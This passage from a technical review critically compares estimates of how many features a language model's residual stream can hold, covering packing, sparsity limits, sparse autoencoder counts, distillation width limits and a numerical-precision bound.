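Training has a clearer effect on the feature directions. At width 400 with 800 features, the fourth-power networks' directions let a linear readout with a threshold detect every feature for every pattern of up to 10 active features. The maximum is 8 for random directions and 1 for the squared-error networks' directions. The fourth-power networks' advantage over random directions shrinks with width. The underlying measure was 42% higher than for random directions at width 50 and 18% higher at width 400, but the paper's results don't establish whether this decline reflects a limit or too little training for the larger networks.

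This task can settle only part of the dispute, because each output depends on a single input and the network never has to combine two features. Later experiments by Adler and colleagues, which Adler and Shavit cite, provide evidence closer to the AND problem. In those experiments, small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent developed the same output channels as the construction, with both inputs of an AND routed to a shared set of neurons.

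## Estimating the capacity of a real residual stream

The limits above apply to layers with a specified set of features. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features or knows how many are active at once. Researchers have therefore estimated capacity from things they can measure, such as token embeddings, sparse autoencoders and the losses of models of different widths. The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because the researchers counted different things.

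### A packing estimate for Llama 2 7B

Guha estimates how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in the residual streams of dozens of open models. The worked example is Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Guha first sets a tolerance ε equal to the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings. For Llama 2 7B, ε is 0.0645. Most pairs of tokens are unrelated and have cosines near zero, while related pairs such as "cat" and "Cat" form a tail of larger values. ε is meant to separate accidental overlap, which the model tolerates, from overlap that carries meaning.

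The next step converts this tolerance into a number of directions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma with its standard constant gives only about 8. Guha then generated sets of random vectors, recorded the largest cosine in the best of 1,000 sets of each size, and fitted the constant to these results:

$$n = e^{d\varepsilon^2/3.03}$$

This gives 277 directions, but the model has 32,000 token embeddings. Guha concludes that training packs embeddings far more tightly than chance does. To imitate training, he used gradient descent to reduce the largest cosines in sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors, at widths from 32 to 4,096. One fitted constant describes these optimised sets well:

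$$n = d\,e^{d\varepsilon^2/1.29}$$

A version with four fitted constants is slightly more accurate, and Guha uses it to estimate the capacity of individual models. It gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

The models fall into two groups. Those with ε above 0.2 mostly use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token, and Guha considers the formula meaningless for them. The others have ε below 0.1, and their estimates run from about half a million to $10^{11}$, except for Llama 2 70B, an outlier at $8 \times 10^{15}$.

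### How much the answer depends on the tolerance

At width 8,192, increasing ε from 0.05 to 0.09 raises Guha's estimate from $2.4 \times 10^8$ to $2 \times 10^{14}$, about six orders of magnitude. Widening a layer has a much smaller effect. At ε = 0.09, going from 2,048 to 3,072 dimensions multiplies the estimate by 30.

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, but their tolerances are 0.0996 and 0.0441. The capacity estimate for Llama 2 is nearly 200 million times the estimate for Llama 3.1. The two models are unlikely to differ this much in how many features they can store.

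The estimate also depends on which formula is fitted. For Llama 2 7B, the formula with one constant gives 2.2 billion directions, while the one with four gives about 40 million. Both fit the optimised sets closely, with average errors of 7.9% and 5.4%. But no set had more than 32,000 vectors, so even the lower estimate extrapolates by a factor of more than 1,000.

Guha's formula describes what one optimiser achieved, so it is not an upper bound, although Guha calls it one. At width 4,096 and a tolerance of 1/64, it gives about 9,500 directions, while the mutually unbiased bases described earlier supply 8.4 million.

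Guha acknowledges several of these problems. He calls the two-standard-deviation cut-off a heuristic, the absolute numbers unreliable, and the step from token embeddings to features a hypothesis. He also notes that features share the available directions with the input and output vectors of the 32,000 tokens, which already take up about 64,000 of them, and that a model may have room for a feature without having learned it. He recommends using the estimate only to compare models, but judging by the two 70B models, even comparisons can mislead.

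### A typical cosine in place of the largest

The comparison between 277 and 32,000 has a more basic error. Both formulas relate the number of vectors to the largest cosine between any two of them, but the comparison uses the mean plus two standard deviations instead. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, 2.3% of pairs exceed that value, or about 12 million of the 512 million pairs among 32,000 tokens.

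Random vectors show the effect of this substitution. At width 4,096, their cosines have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64, so the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.031 however many vectors there are. Putting 0.031 into the random-vector formula gives

$$e^{4/3.03} \approx 3.7$$

The formula therefore predicts fewer than four directions for 32,000 random vectors, an even larger underestimate than for the trained embeddings. Since the formula also underestimates the count without training, the underestimate is not evidence that trained embeddings are packed better than random ones.

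Guha's measure of overlap is $\mu + 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cosines. It is 0.0645 for the trained embeddings of Llama 2 7B and 0.031 for random vectors. The mean squared cosine is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, which is at least $(\mu + 2\sigma)^2/5$. For Llama 2 7B it is therefore at least 0.00083, which is 3.4 times the value of $1/d$ for random directions. Some of the extra overlap comes from related words, and placing these close together may be useful to the model.

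A fair test would compare the largest cosine between unrelated tokens with the largest cosine between the same number of random vectors. For 32,000 random vectors at this width, the largest cosine is about 0.09.

The substitution also makes the estimate rise as the embeddings become less orthogonal. For a model of width 4,096, Guha's four-constant formula would give about 86,000 directions with random embeddings. With the trained embeddings, which overlap more, it gives 40 million.

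Guha also finds that wider models tend to have smaller tolerances and suggests, among other explanations, that they may give up capacity for more reliable readout. The trend may simply arise because cosines between random directions shrink as $1/\sqrt d$, which would make the measured tolerance fall with width even if training did not favor orthogonality.

Even if 40 million directions with no cosine above 0.0645 existed, their number alone would be a poor guide to how many features the network could use at once, because the worst-case guarantee for a threshold readout would cover at most seven active features.

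### Starting from the number of active features

The typical-case limit for a threshold readout, $k \approx d/(8 \ln n)$, can be solved for the total number of features:

$$n \approx e^{d/(8k)}$$

At width 4,096, this formula gives a capacity of about $10^{11}$ features when 20 are active and about one million when 37 are active. It takes the number of active features as an input, whereas Guha's takes a tolerance on cosines.

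A better threshold changes the total enormously. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact constants for random directions and random sets of active features, in the limit of large $k$ and $n$. For reading single features, their general formula can be understood in three steps:

1. The cross-talk on every reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$.
2. The largest of about $n$ inactive readings is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above 0. The smallest of $k$ active readings is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ standard deviations below 1.
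3. A threshold can separate the two groups if these distances together are less than 1. The required width is therefore $d = 2k\,(\sqrt{\ln n} + \sqrt{\ln k})^2$.

With the threshold fixed at ½, the same reasoning gives the earlier formula, $d = 8k \ln n$. The table gives the value of $n$ from each formula at width 4,096.

| Active features | Total features, threshold ½ | Total features, best threshold |
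|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10^{11}$ | $4 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 37 | 1 million | $2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 50 | 28,000 | 300 million |
| 62 | 3,900 | 1 million |
| 100 | 170 | 290 |

Totals below 4,096 mean only that random directions are a poor choice, since the layer could store 4,096 features at right angles.

The theory limits the number of active features fairly tightly but the total number only loosely. With 37 active features, moving the threshold raises the possible total from one million to $2 \times 10^{13}$. With one million total features, the same change raises the number that can be active only from 37 to 62. At a threshold of ½, going from one million to one billion total features lowers the number that can be active only from 37 to 25.

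How many features can be active at once still depends on the readout. At width 4,096 with one million features, basis pursuit can recover roughly 250 to 370 active features. If later neurons must instead compute the AND of every pair of features directly from the stored activations, the formula from Li and colleagues allows only about 24, even with the best bias.

Other constraints probably limit the number of features before interference does. If $10^{11}$ features fire equally often and 20 are active at a time, each fires on about one input in 5 billion, so the network sees few examples of each during training. A fixed-depth network can also compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ outputs, which is about two million at this width, ignoring constants.

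### What sparse autoencoders count

The sparsity estimate requires the number of active features in a real model, which usually comes from a sparse autoencoder. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. An autoencoder's latents are the directions in its dictionary, and the researchers called a latent dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens.

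| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents that fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

The researchers chose the dictionary sizes, so these totals are not counts of the model's features. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of latents grew steadily with the computing budget, so a larger budget would have produced a larger dictionary for the same layer. Even the number of latents that fired grew more than tenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest.

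Larger dictionaries can also divide one feature among several latents. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can split features this way and still score well on standard evaluations. For example, a small dictionary could merge a model's features for "dog" and "golden retriever" into one latent, while a large one could split "golden retriever" into several latents according to the kind of text in which it appears.

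The count could also be too low. A latent that fires on one token in 100 million would usually look dead in a sample of 10 million tokens, even if it represented a real feature. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, may also contain features that the dictionary missed.

The number of active latents also depends on the method. A stronger penalty on activity in the training loss generally leaves fewer latents active. In some newer autoencoders, researchers set the number directly, so it does not measure how many features are active in the model.

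A latent can describe the activations well without the model using it. Shi and colleagues separate evidence that a feature can be read from evidence that changing it changes behaviour. Templeton and colleagues tested how changing selected latents affected behaviour, including one that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and images of it. These tests don't establish that most of the 12 million latents matter to the model.

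### Comparing the counts with the theory

If the largest dictionary listed the true features, with 12 million in total and 300 active, a clean readout with a threshold of ½ would need a width of about 39,000. With the best threshold it would need about 25,000, and basis pursuit would need about 4,700. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot check which of these readouts would work.

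Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on three layers of Pythia-410M, a small open language model with a width of 1,024. In the layer 12 autoencoder, 28,665 latents were alive and about 218 were active at a time.

With 28,665 random directions in a space of width 1,024, reading out features with a threshold of ½ works for up to about 12 active features, and the best threshold raises this to about 20. Even basis pursuit works only up to about 150, by Donoho and Tanner's formula, which is fewer than the 218 active features reported for the autoencoder.

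The most likely explanation is that the latents do not match the features in the theory. Their directions may not be random, and they may not fire independently. Their values also differ, and cross-talk depends on the sum of the squared values. For example, if 10 latents have value 1 and 208 have value 0.1, the squared values add up to about 12, so the 218 active latents produce about as much cross-talk as 12 features with value 1. A threshold readout could find the 10 strong features, but it would miss most of the weak ones.

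### A width limit in distillation

Sarkar and Deka use these counts to predict how narrow a model can be before it has to drop features. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. If each feature fires with probability $p$, they assume that a student of width $d$ can keep at most

$$\frac{d}{p \ln(1/p)}$$

of the teacher's features and loses the least important ones. Setting this number equal to $n$ gives a width of $k \ln(n/k)$, the critical width that Guo and colleagues later derived for the toy model. For layer 12 it is 1,065, slightly more than the teacher's own width of 1,024.

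They distilled Pythia-410M into students of five widths. The loss measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's.

| Student width | Parameters | Features the formula keeps | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 |

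The loss falls with width, as predicted. After Sarkar and Deka scale the prediction and add a constant, it explains 99.3% of the variation in loss. But wider students also have many more parameters, so almost any theory based on model size would predict that they have lower loss. A simple power law in width fits these five points slightly better without needing a feature count, though it has one more fitted constant.

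The strongest reason for doubt is the widest student's loss of 0.586. That student has the same width, depth and number of parameters as the teacher, so a copy of the teacher would have zero loss, and the loss cannot come from a shortage of width. Incomplete training is a better explanation than Sarkar and Deka's, which is that the loss is an architectural baseline. When they trained the narrowest student for 40,000 steps instead of 30,000, its loss fell by another 2.8%, so at least one student was still improving.

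Uncertainty in the autoencoder's counts also makes the critical width uncertain. For layer 8, the paper gives about 7,400 active latents in its description of training but 235 in its table of results. The critical width is 1,147 with 235 active latents and would be about 10,600 with 7,400.

The tests on small toy networks are also hard to interpret. The paper reports a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual losses and a median accuracy above 93%, but also a mean error of 93.9%. Either a minority of predictions are very far off, or the last figure is an accuracy mislabelled as an error.

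Sarkar and Deka also trained linear probes for six properties, such as whether a text is in French or contains code. In the narrowest student, probe accuracy differed from the teacher's by only 1.27 percentage points on average, although the formula implies that this student has lost 88% of the features. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the missing features are fine-grained and that each adds little to the loss. The probe results are consistent with this, but none of the six properties is fine-grained.

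### Width and loss across language models

Liu and colleagues avoided autoencoders by treating each token as a feature. They examined four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and measured the overlaps between the rows of the output matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The mean squared cosine between rows fell roughly as $1/d$.

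Random directions would give this value, which is close to the lowest possible. The rows are therefore spread fairly evenly over the space. But the result doesn't show how many other features the stream holds, and it would look the same for any vocabulary much larger than $d$.

The vocabularies are also too small to test a packing limit. Liu and colleagues note that all the tokens could have overlaps near $1/\sqrt d$ as long as there are fewer than about $d^2/2$ of them. At width 4,096 this is 8.4 million tokens, far more than in any vocabulary discussed here.

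In their toy model, the loss also falls as $1/d$ when every feature is stored. They tested this in language models by fitting the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to $1/d^{a}$. The constant represents the unpredictability of text itself and was fitted separately for each model family and test dataset. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results on the Chinchilla models, a separate series, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

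An exponent near 1 matches the interference account's prediction, but the models also became deeper as they became wider. Liu and colleagues distinguish the loss due to representing tokens from the loss due to processing them, and expect the two to fall at similar rates across these models, so the exponent cannot show how much of the loss comes from interference. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

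### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reduce the dependence on dictionary size by weighting each latent by how much it is used. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation over a dataset, the number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

If 1,000 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 1,000. If one latent has half the total and 1,000 others split the rest equally, $F$ is only 63. Latents that are dead or almost never fire have little effect on $F$.

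Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of neurons to measure superposition. In toy models, where they knew the true value, the measure had a 0.94 correlation with it. The measure also levelled off as they enlarged the dictionary, if they chose the sparsity penalty well. In Pythia-70M, a smaller model of the same series, it peaked in the early feed-forward layers and then declined. In networks that they compressed after training on algorithmic tasks, it stayed at about 1 or below.

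The measure $F$ is better suited to comparing layers than to counting features. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and cite Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem limits the number of bits in a message, not the number of neurons. For example, if 1,000 equally common features fire one at a time, $F$ = 1,000, but identifying which one fired takes only about 10 bits.

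The total activation also doesn't measure how many features fire together. Suppose two layers each have 1,000 equally used features, with one active per input in the first layer and 100 in the second. Both have $F$ = 1,000, but the variance of the cross-talk on a reading is 100 times as large in the second.

### A limit from numerical precision

The estimates above depend on a particular readout or a particular set of directions. The limit on distinguishable messages from the first section depends on neither. Shi and colleagues state it for activations in which every coordinate lies between $-R$ and $R$ and two values are distinguishable only if they differ by at least δ. Each coordinate then has at most $1 + 2R/\delta$ distinguishable levels, so $d$ coordinates can carry at most

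$$d \log_2\left(1 + \frac{2R}{\delta}\right)$$

bits. With $R$ = 4 and δ = 0.5 there are 17 levels, and a layer of width 4,096 carries at most about 16,700 bits.

For on-or-off features, the layer has to distinguish every possible set of $k$ active features among $n$. Identifying 37 active features out of one million takes about 594 bits, less than 4% of the layer's maximum. By this limit, about 1,550 of the million features could be active at once, or, with only 37 active, the total number of features could reach about $10^{137}$.

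With one million features at width 4,096, no decoder can exceed the limit of about 1,550 active features, but a threshold readout handles only 37 to 62 and basis pursuit up to about 370. Reaching the limit would require a code and decoder that use nearly every distinguishable activation vector. The limit also depends on the noise, since a layer with 257 distinguishable levels per coordinate could carry almost twice as many bits as one with 17. Nobody has measured how finely the later layers of a language model distinguish activations, so the values of $R$ and δ here are only examples.

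### Inputs and weakest assumptions

| Estimate | Inputs | Output | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, from Guha | Width 4,096; token-embedding cosines | 40 million directions | A typical cosine can stand in for the largest |
| Sparsity, threshold ½ | Width 4,096; 20 or 37 active features | $10^{11}$ or $10^6$ features | Features fire independently with equal values |
| Sparsity, best threshold, from Li and colleagues | Width 4,096; 37 active features | $2 \times 10^{13}$ features | The same, with random directions |
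| Autoencoder, from Templeton and colleagues | Activations of one layer; a chosen dictionary size and sparsity penalty | Up to 12 million live latents; under 300 active | Each latent is one feature of the model |
| Distillation, from Sarkar and Deka | 28,665 live latents; 218 active | Critical width 1,065 | The loss comes from dropped features |
| Width and loss, from Liu and colleagues | Output matrices and losses of four model families | Squared overlap about $1/d$; loss exponent 0.91 | Tokens can stand in for features |
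| Effective features, from Bereska and colleagues | Each latent's share of total activation | A weighted count for each layer | Activation shares measure the neurons a layer would need |
| Precision, from Shi and colleagues | Width 4,096; 17 levels per coordinate | At most 16,700 bits | The number of levels is known |
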